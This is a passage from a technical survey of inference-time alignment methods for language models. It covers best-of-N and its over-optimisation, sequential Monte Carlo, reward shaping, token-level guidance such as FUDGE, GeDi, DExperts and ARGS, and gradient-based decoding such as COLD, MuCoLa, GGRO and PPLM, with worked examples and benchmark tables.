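1. Start K drafts and extend each with a token or block from the base model.
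2. Weight each draft by how much more promising it has become. A "twist function", usually a trained network, estimates the promise of an unfinished text.
3. Draw K drafts from this set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising drafts tend to get copied and poor ones tend to disappear.
4. Repeat until the answers are complete. In the last round, use the real score instead of the estimate, and return one of the drafts at random according to the final weights.

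The ideal twist function is W, the average used to compute the exact value function. For the barking dog at β = 1, W was about 0.21 after "Call" and 1 after "Talk". If nine of ten drafts begin with "Call" and one begins with "Talk", the nine have a total weight of about 1.9 and the one has a weight of 1. After resampling, about 3.4 of the ten drafts will begin with "Talk" on average, which matches the tilted distribution's probability of 0.34.

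Because the last round uses the real score, a poor twist function makes the method wasteful but doesn't change what it converges to as K grows. With few drafts, a poor twist function can still cause the method to discard one that would have ended well, as Hwang and colleagues suspected their value network did on TextCraft. Copying also reduces variety, and the finished drafts may all share the same opening. Zhao and colleagues used the method for tasks such as writing reviews with a chosen sentiment, and to estimate how far other samplers' output is from the tilted distribution.

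### Drafting with a smaller model

Drawing many candidates from a large model is expensive. In Guided Speculative Inference, Geuter and colleagues have a small model write the candidates and bring in the large model only when they look poor. The method works through a problem one reasoning step at a time. The small model drafts N versions of the next step, and each gets an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = r + β × log(p_large / p_small)

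The second term lowers the reward of steps that the small model is more likely to generate than the large model. With this correction, soft selection among the small model's drafts approximates the large model's tilted distribution. The system keeps the selected draft if its adjusted reward is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the large model generates N candidates, and the system chooses among them with soft best-of-N.

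The correction can catch errors that the reward model misses. In one maths problem, the small model rounded 233/43 to 5.5, and the reward model scored this step 0.998 out of 1. The large model gave the step a probability about 24 million times lower than the small model did, which brought the adjusted reward down to 0.148. The large model then rewrote the step with the correct value, 5.4186. The correction also sometimes rejects a correct step because the large model would have worded it differently.

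The experiments covered five maths and science benchmarks and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model. These are the average results for the small and large Qwen3 models, which have 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The times are the reported seconds per step multiplied by the number of steps.

| Method | Candidates per step | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, soft best-of-N | 16 | 58.5 | 26.4 |
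| Guided Speculative Inference | 4 | 65.2 | 15.0 |
| Guided Speculative Inference | 16 | 66.9 | 33.3 |
| Large model, no selection | 1 | 67.5 | 13.7 |
| Large model, soft best-of-N | 4 | 68.9 | 20.7 |
| Large model, soft best-of-N | 16 | 69.4 | 45.1 |

With the same number of candidates, the method is 26% to 28% faster than soft best-of-N with the large model but a few points less accurate. It clearly beats an earlier method that accepts drafts based on the plain reward. That earlier method scored 60.9% with 16 candidates and accepted 98% of the small model's steps.

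But the large model did even better, and in less time, when it wrote one candidate per step. On this pair of models, the method seems hard to justify beyond a single candidate. It fares better on an older pair, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With four candidates it reached 59.5% in 4.6 seconds, while the large model reached 58.2% in 3.6 seconds with one candidate and 61.3% in 5.8 seconds with four. At 64 candidates the method was no longer faster than the large model, partly because the reward model takes up so much of the time.

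### Why more samples can hurt

With a perfect scorer, more samples could only help. Suppose instead that a scorer ranks answers correctly except for its top 5%, which are worthless. For the barking dog, these might be answers that overflow with sympathy and contain no advice. Let the true quality of every other answer equal its percentile in the ranking. Best-of-N then gives:

| N | Chance of returning a worthless answer | Average true quality |
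|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.04 |

The measured score in the table keeps rising as the sample grows. True quality rises at first, because the scorer is mostly right, and then collapses, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a poor candidate that the scorer mistakenly rates highest, which best-of-N then picks. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most.

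Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model to represent true preferences. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its choices and optimised against those. The score from the large model rose and then fell. For best-of-N, it followed d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = a/(2b). Larger proxies and more training data generally gave better results, so the remedies were to improve the proxy or stop before the peak. The models are old, but later studies still use the same design.

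Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds where to stop. It needs a set of answers with both the ordinary score and a true score, which might come from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use. It converts the ordinary scores to percentiles and looks for the setting at which slightly stronger selection no longer changes the average true score. In the example above, this happens at N = 3.9, which rounds to 4. HedgeTune can also tune β in soft best-of-N or μ in Best-of-Poisson. The calibration happens once and can only be as good as the judge.

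They tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. An established reward model supplied the true scores. Tiny proxy models supplied the scores used for selection, after training on 10,000 to 80,000 of the reward model's comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels corrupted. When best-of-N over-optimised, tuning N or μ found the peak in true reward, and soft best-of-N with a tuned β reached that peak without the later fall. When a proxy consistently disagreed with the true score, no steering worked best. In a separate artificial test, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. Tuned soft best-of-N gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N from around 50 samples onwards.

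HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality, as a function of N, has at most one turning point. The paper states this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too strong. If only answers scoring between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 1% are good, best-of-N returns a good answer with a probability of 0.11 at N = 1, 0.13 at N = 2, 0.09 at N = 7 and 0.47 at N = 64, which gives two turning points. The theorem does hold for best-of-N if quality rises with the score and then falls, which is probably the usual case. Checking a wide range of N is still worthwhile before settling on the first peak. The theorem also allows for quality that never falls, so over-optimisation depends on the scorer, although the paper describes it as inevitable.

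Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, construct cases in which best-of-N falls short of the best achievable true reward by at least about 0.17 × √N × ε, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. In these cases, quadrupling the number of samples doubles the minimum shortfall.

A reward model with a small average error can still overrate rare answers by much more. If the average error is at most ε, an answer with probability 3/N can be overrated by as much as ε × √(N/3), and it will appear among N samples more than 95% of the time. With ε = 0.02, the possible overrating is 0.09 at N = 64 and 0.37 at N = 1,024. These are worst cases, and an ordinary prompt may have no such answer, but they show that a reward model's average accuracy can't guarantee that heavy sampling is safe.

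As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose being pessimistic about high scores. Best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by up to N. Their method instead uses rejection sampling to multiply the probability by an amount proportional to how far the answer's score exceeds a cut-off, and drops answers below the cut-off. This limits the boost to a rare answer with a very high score, however many samples the system draws. They prove that, with a suitable setting, performance doesn't get worse as N grows, and they support this result with experiments on several tasks and models.

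### Reshaping the reward

Pessimism limits how strongly a system responds to the score, whereas *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes the score itself. It addresses the problem that a model's existing tendencies can outweigh what the user wants, as when the tilted distribution still gave the council a higher probability than the neighbour. Exaggerating the reward fixes this but risks over-optimisation.

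They treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader picks a reward between 0 and a limit B to maximize the user's expected utility, knowing that the follower, the steered model, will respond with the tilted distribution for that reward.

The best reward function gives the full reward B to answers whose utility is above a threshold and nothing to those below it. The threshold differs for each prompt and equals the steered model's average utility on that prompt. A system can estimate it from a handful of base-model samples.

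In the barking dog example, let utility be minus the cost, with B = 3 and β = 1. The threshold is then −0.52, so talking to the neighbour is the only option that gets the reward. The table compares this with stretching the original scores to fill the range from 0 to 3.

| Answer | Stretched reward | Probability | Threshold reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the police. | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.21 |
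| Call the council. | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Talk to your neighbour. | 3 | 0.51 | 3 | 0.69 |

The threshold lowers the average cost from 0.64 to 0.52. It also makes the worst answer more likely, because the police and council answers now get the same reward and the base model gives the police answer a higher probability. A designer who cares mainly about avoiding the worst answers might prefer the stretched version. Wang, Lin and colleagues replace the hard threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, mainly because a hard threshold reacts too sharply to small changes in the score. The curve also restores some of the difference in reward between poor and terrible answers.

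The limit B restrains over-optimisation because no answer's probability can rise relative to another's by more than a factor of e^(B/β), or about 20 in this example. One experiment tested the effect of a limit by steering Qwen3-8B one token at a time with increasing strength. Without a limit, the average reward kept rising, but at high strength GPT-4 rated fewer than 40% of the answers as at least as good as the unsteered model's. Capping each token's reward at 2 prevented this decline. However, a plain cap treats all answers above the limit as equally good, and in one setting it gave a lower average reward than no cap.

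The main experiments applied the reshaped reward to two token-level methods, so they don't show how well it would work with best-of-N. With those two methods, it achieved the highest average reward in all six comparisons with the original reward and two simple rescalings. Its gains over the original reward ranged from 0.10 (3.23 to 3.33) to 0.32 (2.97 to 3.29). On average, GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as those from the original reward 67% of the time. The reshaped reward also scored higher with a 27-billion-parameter model, at −6.31 against −6.80.

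The same reward model steered and scored the text in these comparisons, so some of the gain could be over-optimisation. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore used a different reward model to score the answers in three settings. The advantage remained in all three, but in one it nearly disappeared (−4.52 against −4.58). In that setting, the two reward models ranked pairs of answers differently 40% of the time.

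## How can it guide each token as the answer is written?

Token-level guidance gets around the coverage limit of sampling by changing the probabilities during writing, so text that the base model would almost never produce can become likely. At each step, the system scores candidates for the next token and applies the rule given earlier:

new logit = old logit + weight × score

The rule doesn't specify where the score comes from. Researchers have tried classifiers, pairs of language models, reward models and value functions, all of which have to score an incomplete answer.

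### A classifier of the finished text

Suppose the answer about the barking dog so far reads "First," and the company wants it to be friendly. For each possible next word, a classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be friendly. The word's score is the logarithm of that probability.

| Next word | Base probability | Chance of a friendly answer | Steered, weight 1 | Steered, weight 2 |
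|---|---|---|---|---|
| complain | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| talk | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| retaliate | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Adding the logarithm of a number to a token's logit multiplies the token's probability by that number, before normalization. At weight 1 the products are 0.15, 0.27 and 0.01, and dividing them by their sum gives the fourth column, which is Bayes' rule. If the classifier is exact, the steered model writes as the base model does in the cases where its answer turns out friendly. The result also matches the exact value function for a cost of zero on friendly answers and an infinite cost on all others. A weight of 2 steers more strongly, but the result no longer has this interpretation.

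In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained such classifiers on every opening of a text, giving each opening the label of the whole text. The classifier therefore learns to predict how a text will turn out, which allows a kind of planning. In one test, a line of verse had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, the word "clear" already fitted the sentence, but FUDGE wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" would be the tenth syllable.

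The test used the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, GPT-2 had to write a second in the right metre that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a small classifier for each requirement and added up the three scores. The steered model met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the unsteered one. Shakespeare's own couplets passed only 45% of the time, because the automatic checker rejects archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes. Steering made the verse less fluent, raising its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, from 44 to 71.

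A second test, writing about a topic such as space or politics, shows why predicting the future matters. A simpler method that just raised the logits of words on a topic list often degenerated into repeating those words. Human raters found 49% of its texts on topic and gave them 2.5 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 75% and 4.2 for FUDGE's texts.

FUDGE needs a separate classifier result for every candidate token, so it considers only the 200 most probable ones and uses very small classifiers.

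### Comparing two language models

A language model gives probabilities for its whole vocabulary in a single run, so it can be used to score every possible next token at once. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a small model to write in two modes, such as positive and negative, depending on a label placed before the text. Running the model once in each mode and applying Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label for every possible next token. Suppose the text so far is equally likely in both modes, and the model gives "delightful" a probability of 0.04 in the positive mode and 0.01 in the negative one. The text including "delightful" then has a 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 80% chance of being positive. Krause and colleagues estimate that this method takes about 10,000 times less computation than running an ordinary classifier on each token of a typical vocabulary.

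The comparison also cancels biases that the two modes share. The sentiment model was trained on film reviews, so both modes made words like "cinematic" more likely. Annotators thought 61% of its continuations of book chapter openings resembled film reviews when it wrote alone in the positive mode, compared with 2% when it guided GPT-2 XL. They rated the guided text 3.65 out of 5 for positivity when it was steered towards positive sentiment and 1.98 when it was steered towards negative, compared with 3.18 without steering. In a separate test of 100 samples per model, guidance lowered average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, with no loss of linguistic quality. Generation took about 1.6 times as long as normal.

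Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the classification step and used the difference in logits directly:

new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

The expert is a model fine-tuned on desirable text, and the anti-expert is one fine-tuned on undesirable text. For toxicity, the expert was trained on 1.4 million harmless online comments and the anti-expert on 160,000 toxic ones. Emulated fine-tuning later used the same arithmetic with a tuned and an untuned model.

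The researchers generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored them with Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 52.0 | 25 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 46.4 | 41 |
| GeDi | 21.7 | 60 |
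| Anti-expert only, no expert | 19.1 | 52 |
| DExperts | 12.8 | 32 |

The toxic examples evidently accounted for most of the reduction in toxicity, although the expert made the text more fluent. The method matched GeDi after only three minutes of fine-tuning on the equivalent of about 650 comments.

Human judges saw a smaller effect. They rated DExperts' text less toxic than GPT-2's only ten percentage points more often than they rated it more toxic. This is compatible with the automatic result, because the judges compared individual continuations, most of them presumably harmless, while the automatic measure is based on the most toxic of 25.

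DExperts also worked on a commercial model, GPT-3 Ada, through an interface that gave probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. It reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. The method needs these probabilities but not access to the model's weights.

### Reward models on unfinished text

Deng and Raffel score every prefix with a reward model that outputs a reward between 0 and 1. They train it on the squared error at each position multiplied by the position number, so errors count for more near the end, where more text is available. The model reads only from left to right, so it can store its earlier computations and process only the new candidate token each time.

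They repeated the toxicity test and rescored the older methods' text. Their method, RAD, considered the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 25.7 | 11 |
| GeDi | 5.5 | 60 |
| DExperts | 2.1 | 32 |
| RAD, weight 10 | 7.6 | 13 |
| RAD, weight 100 | 0.5 | 14 |
| RAD, weight 300 | 0.1 | 20 |

RAD offers a good trade-off here, and its weight gives simple control over the balance between low toxicity and fluency. Deng and Raffel's conclusion that RAD matches retrained models is less certain, because they took the toxicity scores of the two best retrained models from an earlier paper, and Perspective API had changed a lot since then (the rate for DExperts had been 12.8% in 2021). Part of RAD's advantage in fluency probably also comes from sampling among only 20 tokens, since with 50 tokens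 and a weight of 10 its perplexity was 17 instead of 13.

Steering a larger model from another family was harder. On LLaMA 65B, a weight of 100 lowered the rate from 21.5% to 8.1%. Raising the weight to 500 lowered it to 1.9% but nearly tripled perplexity. Deng and Raffel suspect that differences in how the two models split text into tokens distorted the scores.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model, trained on comparisons of complete answers, instead of a specially trained scorer. At each step, the reward model scores the text so far with each of the 10 or 40 most probable tokens added. In the main version, the system then picks the token with the highest combined score from the language model and the reward model.

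With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a weight of 1.5, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. The same reward model did the steering and the scoring, so the gain mainly shows that the search works. In a separate check on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the steered answer at least as good as the greedy one 64% of the time. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, though. When a user wanted help with a Christmas light show, it repeatedly asked the same question about strings of lights. Against ordinary top-k sampling, the figure was 54%. That includes ties, so ARGS may not have won more comparisons than the 46% it lost.

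As the reward weight increased, the average reward rose and then fell, whereas over-optimisation in best-of-N does not lower the measured score. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight favours tokens that score well immediately at the expense of the whole answer. ARGS is still used as a baseline, for example in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, with 25 candidates per step and weights of 0.5 or 1.

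### Predicting the average reward

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a value function to predict the average reward of the base model's possible completions. They tried two ways of doing this:

- The first samples complete answers from the base model and trains the network to predict each answer's final reward from all of its openings. A single answer is a noisy guide, but the noise averages out over many of them.
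- The second, CD-Q, trains each prediction to equal the average of the predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only at the end of the answer does it use the actual reward.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that adding this average, times a weight, to the logits gives the best trade-off between expected reward and a KL penalty on the next token, if the unsteered base model writes everything after that token. In practice, the system steers the later tokens too. Unlike the exact value function, the average doesn't account for this.

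Take two tokens with equal base probabilities. After token A, the answer will have a cost of either 0 or 4, with equal chance. After token B, the cost is always 2. The average cost is 2 in both cases, so a method based on averages is indifferent between them. The exact rule compares the averages of exp(−c/β). At β = 1 these are

A: (e^0 + e^(−4)) / 2 ≈ 0.509
B: e^(−2) ≈ 0.135

and A gets a probability of 0.509 / (0.509 + 0.135) ≈ 79%.

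| β | Exact value of A | Exact value of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.80 | −2 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.67 | −2 | 79% |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | −2 | 96% |

Once the system has written A, the tilted distribution at β = 1 leads to the zero-cost answer 98% of the time. Steering by averages picks A only half the time and has an expected cost of 1.04, compared with 0.48 for the exact rule. Adding the KL divergence brings the totals to 1.34 for steering by averages and 1.13 for the exact rule. With weak steering (a large β), the exact value approaches the average and the difference between the two methods disappears.

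The average has an advantage when later steering is unreliable. The exact rule relies on that steering to avoid the cost of 4, and if the steering fails, half the answers that begin with A will be bad. A designer who doesn't trust the scorer might reasonably prefer B.

Mudgal and colleagues tested their method on the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. When the reward was the length of the answer, token-level guidance gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO or DPO. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model, token-level guidance helped little. Using the same value functions to choose among blocks of text helped substantially, though not as much as best-of-N. Larger blocks worked better than smaller ones.

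One likely reason is that the value functions estimated quality poorly. Even with complete answers, they picked the one people preferred only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71% for the reward model used to train them. Such errors hardly mattered in the first test because length is easy to score.

### Why fragments are hard to score

Rashid and colleagues proved that the kind of reward model ARGS relies on could give unfinished answers arbitrary scores. In practice, reward models retain some ability to judge unfinished answers, which Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured in *From Outcomes to Processes*. They took pairs of answers from a preference dataset, cut both off after the same number of tokens and checked whether the reward model still scored the preferred answer higher. It did so for 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50.

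No scorer could reach the 100% that Xie and colleagues treat as ideal, because five tokens often contain nothing to separate a good answer from a bad one, and the better answer may have the worse opening. In their own data, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which stood in for human judges, agreed with the final preference less than 45% of the time after 5 tokens and less than 65% after 50. The reward models agreed with these judges on more than 65% of fragments at every length. So the low figures reflect missing information at least as much as a defect in the reward model, and better training can fix only the defect.

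Rashid and colleagues used a separate reward model to compare their remedy, training on fragments that inherit the full answer's label, with other methods:

| Method | Summaries, GPT-2 Large | Dialogue, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 |
| Trained on fragments | 2.36 | −0.88 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 |

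Training on fragments clearly helped with summaries. It scored 0.09 higher than ARGS on dialogue, but the standard error was about 0.19 on each score, so there may be no difference. Best-of-10 scored much higher than both on dialogue, and it doesn't need to score fragments.

Inherited labels have their own flaw, which Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Suppose the best answer begins with opening P and beats an answer that begins with Q, but the data also contain two bad answers that begin with P and lose to the same Q answer. Q then wins two comparisons out of three, so the trained model will score Q higher and steer away from the best answer, merely because of which comparisons the dataset included.

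They raise a similar objection to value functions based on averages. Suppose opening P leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance, and opening Q always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding prefers Q, although the best answer begins with P. They propose scoring an opening by its best possible continuation, which gives P a 6 and Q a 4. They train a network to estimate this score by requiring the score of each text to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. The network also scores every possible next token in one run. In a summarisation test, this cut the average generation time from 19.4 seconds to 2.99.

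If the target is the tilted distribution, a value function should depend partly on the base model, though Rashid and colleagues argue that it shouldn't depend on it at all, since the base model is the thing to improve. With equal base probabilities for P and Q, the exact rule at β = 1 gives P 79%. But if the reward of 6 follows P only 1% of the time, the exact rule gives P just 7%, because reaching that answer would mean a large departure from the base model. Scoring by the best continuation still gives P 88%. The exact value always lies between the average and the best case, and moves towards the best case as β shrinks. Steering by the best case can still reach the rare answer, but it will lead to a mistake if the scorer has overrated that answer, much as best-of-N does with a very large sample.

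Xie and colleagues aim instead for what they call score consistency. If one complete answer scores at least as high as another, every opening of the first must score at least as high as the matching opening of the second. In the example above, 6 beats 4, so P must score at least as high as Q, but 4 beats −6, so Q must also score at least as high as P. Taken strictly, the rule therefore forces the two openings to tie, and the score can't guide the choice between them.

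Their practical method is less strict. It cuts pairs of answers at random points, drops pairs where an existing reward model's ranking contradicts the label inherited from the full answers, and gives more weight to pairs that model ranks with confidence. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the new scorer raised ARGS's rate of wins and ties against the unsteered model from 56.3% to 57.0%, as judged by GPT-4. With a search that selects longer chunks of text, the rate rose from 68.0% to 74.3%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 2.7 and 4.3 points respectively. Better training on fragments helped less when the system chose single tokens, and chunk-level search with the old scorer still beat token-level guidance with the new one.

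## How can its gradient change the text or the hidden state?

Selection and token-level guidance find better text by comparing the scores of candidates. If the scorer is a neural network, a system can also compute its gradient, which shows how the score would change if each number in the input changed slightly. One backward pass, a calculation also used in training, gives the gradient for every input number. The gradient gives the system a direction in which to change the input, even if none of its samples was good.

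Gradients are hard to apply directly to words because they guide small changes, and there are no intermediate steps between "complain" and "talk". Gradient methods therefore adjust either numbers that represent the words or the hidden state, which already consists of numbers.

### Rewriting a whole text at once

A soft token is a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. Suppose one position in the answer about the barking dog holds this mixture of three words:

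| Word | Share | Cost | Gradient | Share after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complain | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.48 |
| talk | 0.30 | 0.0 | −0.135 | 0.34 |
| retaliate | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.110 | 0.18 |

The average cost is 0.45. Its gradient with respect to a word's logit is the word's share times the difference between the word's cost and the average. Subtracting the gradient from the logits gives the last column and lowers the average cost to 0.42. Many small steps would make the mixture almost entirely "talk".

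Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, did this for every position in a text simultaneously. They defined an energy, a cost for the whole text, as a weighted sum of requirements. One requirement keeps the text fluent by making each soft token match what GPT-2 would predict from the soft tokens before it. Others ask for certain keywords, or for text that makes a given later sentence likely. Each step applies

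new logits = old logits − η × gradient of the energy + random noise

where η is the step size. The noise turns the search for a single best text into a sampling method called Langevin dynamics. With suitably small steps and the right amount of noise, its samples follow a distribution proportional to exp(−energy). If the energy is c/β − log p0, this is p0 × exp(−c/β), which is the tilted distribution before rescaling. In principle, then, Langevin dynamics is another way to reach the target that RLHF approximates by training.

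Soft tokens cause two problems in practice. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) points out that COLD samples from a distribution over continuous vectors, which can differ drastically from the intended distribution over words even though the formulas look alike. COLD also has to turn its mixtures back into words. Choosing the token with the largest share at each position can give clumsy text, because the requirements compete with fluency. COLD therefore chooses tokens from left to right. At each position, it considers only the tokens to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probabilities and picks the one with the highest logit in the soft text.

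Working on the whole text lets a later sentence influence an earlier one. In one test, COLD wrote the missing middle of a story. Human raters gave its sentences 2.96 out of 5 for fitting both the beginning and the end, compared with 2.87 for an earlier gradient method and 2.70 for GPT-2, which wasn't shown the ending. This modest gain took a lot of computation. COLD ran 2,000 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through GPT-2, and in a related test it took 33.6 seconds to generate each one-sentence sample.

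*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced MuCoLa, which saves memory by representing each position as an embedding, the much shorter list of numbers that a model uses for a token at its input. MuCoLa could handle texts of up to 500 tokens, whereas vocabulary-sized mixtures ran out of memory beyond 20. After each step, it moves every vector to the nearest embedding of a real token. Without this correction, most of the low-energy results were garbled, because the networks gave good scores to vectors that don't correspond to any word. However, *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) notes that with the correction, the procedure no longer samples from the intended distribution.

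MuCoLa did well on the toxicity test that Liu, Sap and colleagues had used for DExperts. It produced at least one toxic continuation for 8.8% of prompts, compared with 11.8% for DExperts, and its perplexity was closer to the unsteered model's. A second test required a sentence containing four or five given words:

| Method | Keyword coverage (%) | Perplexity | Human fluency rating (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
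| NeuroLogic, a word search without gradients | 91.0 | 28.6 | 2.53 |
| COLD | 94.5 | 55.0 | 2.07 |
| MuCoLa | 99.7 | 23.5 | 2.29 |

Both gradient methods included more of the keywords, but human raters judged their text less fluent. MuCoLa's low perplexity is misleading here, since GPT-2 XL both guided the text and measured its fluency. Searching for text with high probability under a language model can also lead to repetition, because language models often assign repetitive text a high probability. Many of MuCoLa's 50-token samples became repetitive. The method also took 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary decoding and required the length of the text to be set in advance.

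### Changing one token where the model is unsure

More recent work has brought reward-model gradients to chat models. SEA, a method from 2025, applies Langevin dynamics to the logits of a complete answer. According to *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, by Lin and Zhang, this often produces incoherent text, which the base model then has to tidy up. Their own method, GGRO, inserts single tokens at a few positions and leaves the rest of the writing to the base model:

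1. The base model writes, always taking its most probable token, until it becomes uncertain about the next one. GGRO measures uncertainty by entropy, the sum of −p log p over all possible next tokens. A threshold of 1.5 corresponds to about 4.5 equally likely options. The stretch of text up to that point is a segment.
2. The reward model scores the answer so far, including the segment. A backward pass then estimates how the reward would change if another token replaced the segment's first one.
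3. GGRO takes the token with the most promising estimate as a new first token, and the base model writes a new segment from there.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has a set number of segments, usually eight. It keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on.

Suppose a segment begins "Complain to the council" and the gradient favours "Talk". GGRO restarts the segment with "Talk", and the base model might continue "to your neighbour first". The gradient supplies just one word, so the rest is as fluent as the base model can make it.

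The estimate in step 2 is rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a word is a large one. A token that looks promising may therefore turn out badly. Step 4 reduces this problem because the reward model scores the segments that the base model actually wrote. The reward model still has to score unfinished answers, so Lin and Zhang rely on an earlier finding that scores are fairly consistent when a segment makes sense on its own, as segments between uncertain points usually do.

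The GGRO experiments used Llama models of 8 and 3 billion parameters, each with a reward model of similar size. The safety test used harmful requests in a format designed to get around the model's training, and another model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

| Test | Model | Unsteered | SEA | Best-of-64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers (%, lower is better) | 8B | 54.0 | 42.2 | 34.3 | 26.2 |
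| | 3B | 67.8 | 64.1 | 65.9 | 59.4 |
| Refusals of harmless requests (%, lower is better) | 8B | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| | 3B | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Helpfulness (out of 10) | 8B | 8.03 | 7.34 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| | 3B | 7.66 | 6.89 | 8.11 | 8.11 |
| Science questions, ARC-Challenge (% correct) | 8B | 84.0 | 87.8 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
| | 3B | 80.0 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Harder questions, MMLU-Pro (% correct) | 8B | 44.1 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 54.0 |
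| | 3B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 44.2 | 44.6 |

GGRO's clear advantage over best-of-64 is in safety. One would expect a gradient to help most there, since best-of-64 can't return a safe answer if all 64 samples are unsafe. Some of the improvement may come from greater caution, because GGRO also refused more harmless requests than best-of-64. Many of those requests were for private details of fictional characters, such as Minnie Mouse's home address.

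The other differences are small. The ARC-Challenge score comes from 100 questions and the MMLU-Pro score from 210, so a lead of 1.5 points amounts to two or three questions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated GGRO's answer better in 45.3% of direct comparisons on the 8B model and the best-of-64 answer better in 44.7%.

An ablation separated the gradient's effect from that of choosing among segments by removing the gradient and sampling the segments from the base model instead. Unsafe answers on the 8B model rose from 26% to 38%, but accuracy fell only from 95% to 93% on ARC-Challenge and from 54.0% to 52.9% on MMLU-Pro. The gradient therefore matters a great deal for safety, while most of the gain over the unsteered model in question answering comes from choosing among segments.

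GGRO was also faster than best-of-64 on MMLU-Pro, taking 367 minutes for 100 questions compared with 1,293. On the helpfulness test, where answers were short, it was slower (252 minutes against 201). Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro kept rising as the number of candidate segments grew to eight, while best-of-N began to over-optimise its reward model. Eight is a small number of candidates, so this doesn't show that GGRO avoids over-optimisation.

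### Following a gradient in the hidden state

Changing the hidden state avoids the problem of turning soft tokens back into words, because the model's final layer still produces next-token probabilities no matter how large the change is.

Dathathri and colleagues took this approach in 2019 with PPLM, which changes the keys and values, the results that a model stores from earlier tokens and uses to write the next one. Before each new token, PPLM computes how strongly the text shows the desired topic or sentiment, follows the gradient for 3 to 10 small steps, and recalculates the next-token probabilities. Without constraints, these changes soon produce unrealistic text that merely fools the classifier, so PPLM adds a KL penalty to the objective and mixes the new probabilities with the original ones.

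The experiments compared gradients with selection, using several samples where selection was involved. Human annotators judged whether the text matched the target and rated its fluency out of 5:

| Method | On topic (%) | Fluency, topic test | Right sentiment (%) | Fluency, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 11.1 | 3.60 | 19.3 | 3.54 |
| Selection only | 15.8 | 3.68 | 41.5 | 3.65 |
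| Gradient only | 46.9 | 3.39 | 39.6 | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7 | 3.52 | 73.7 | 3.29 |

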